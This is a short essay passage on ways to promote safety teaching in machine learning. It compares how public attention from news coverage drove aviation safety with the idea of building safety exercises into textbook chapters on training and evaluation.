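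Finally, a document may not need to count the people harmed. The Institute of Medicine committee noted that the risk of dying on a US domestic jet flight had fallen from one in two million in the decade from 1967 to one in eight million, and that some people gave much of the credit to public concern driven by news stories. Plane crashes are so visible that nobody had to estimate a hidden toll. In machine learning, a respected textbook could put safety exercises into its chapters on training and evaluation, and teachers would assign them with the rest. For professors already willing to teach safety, that would probably work faster than a national study. It would do less to persuade a sceptical curriculum committee, whose members can skip the exercises and would want to know how many people current teaching has failed to protect.
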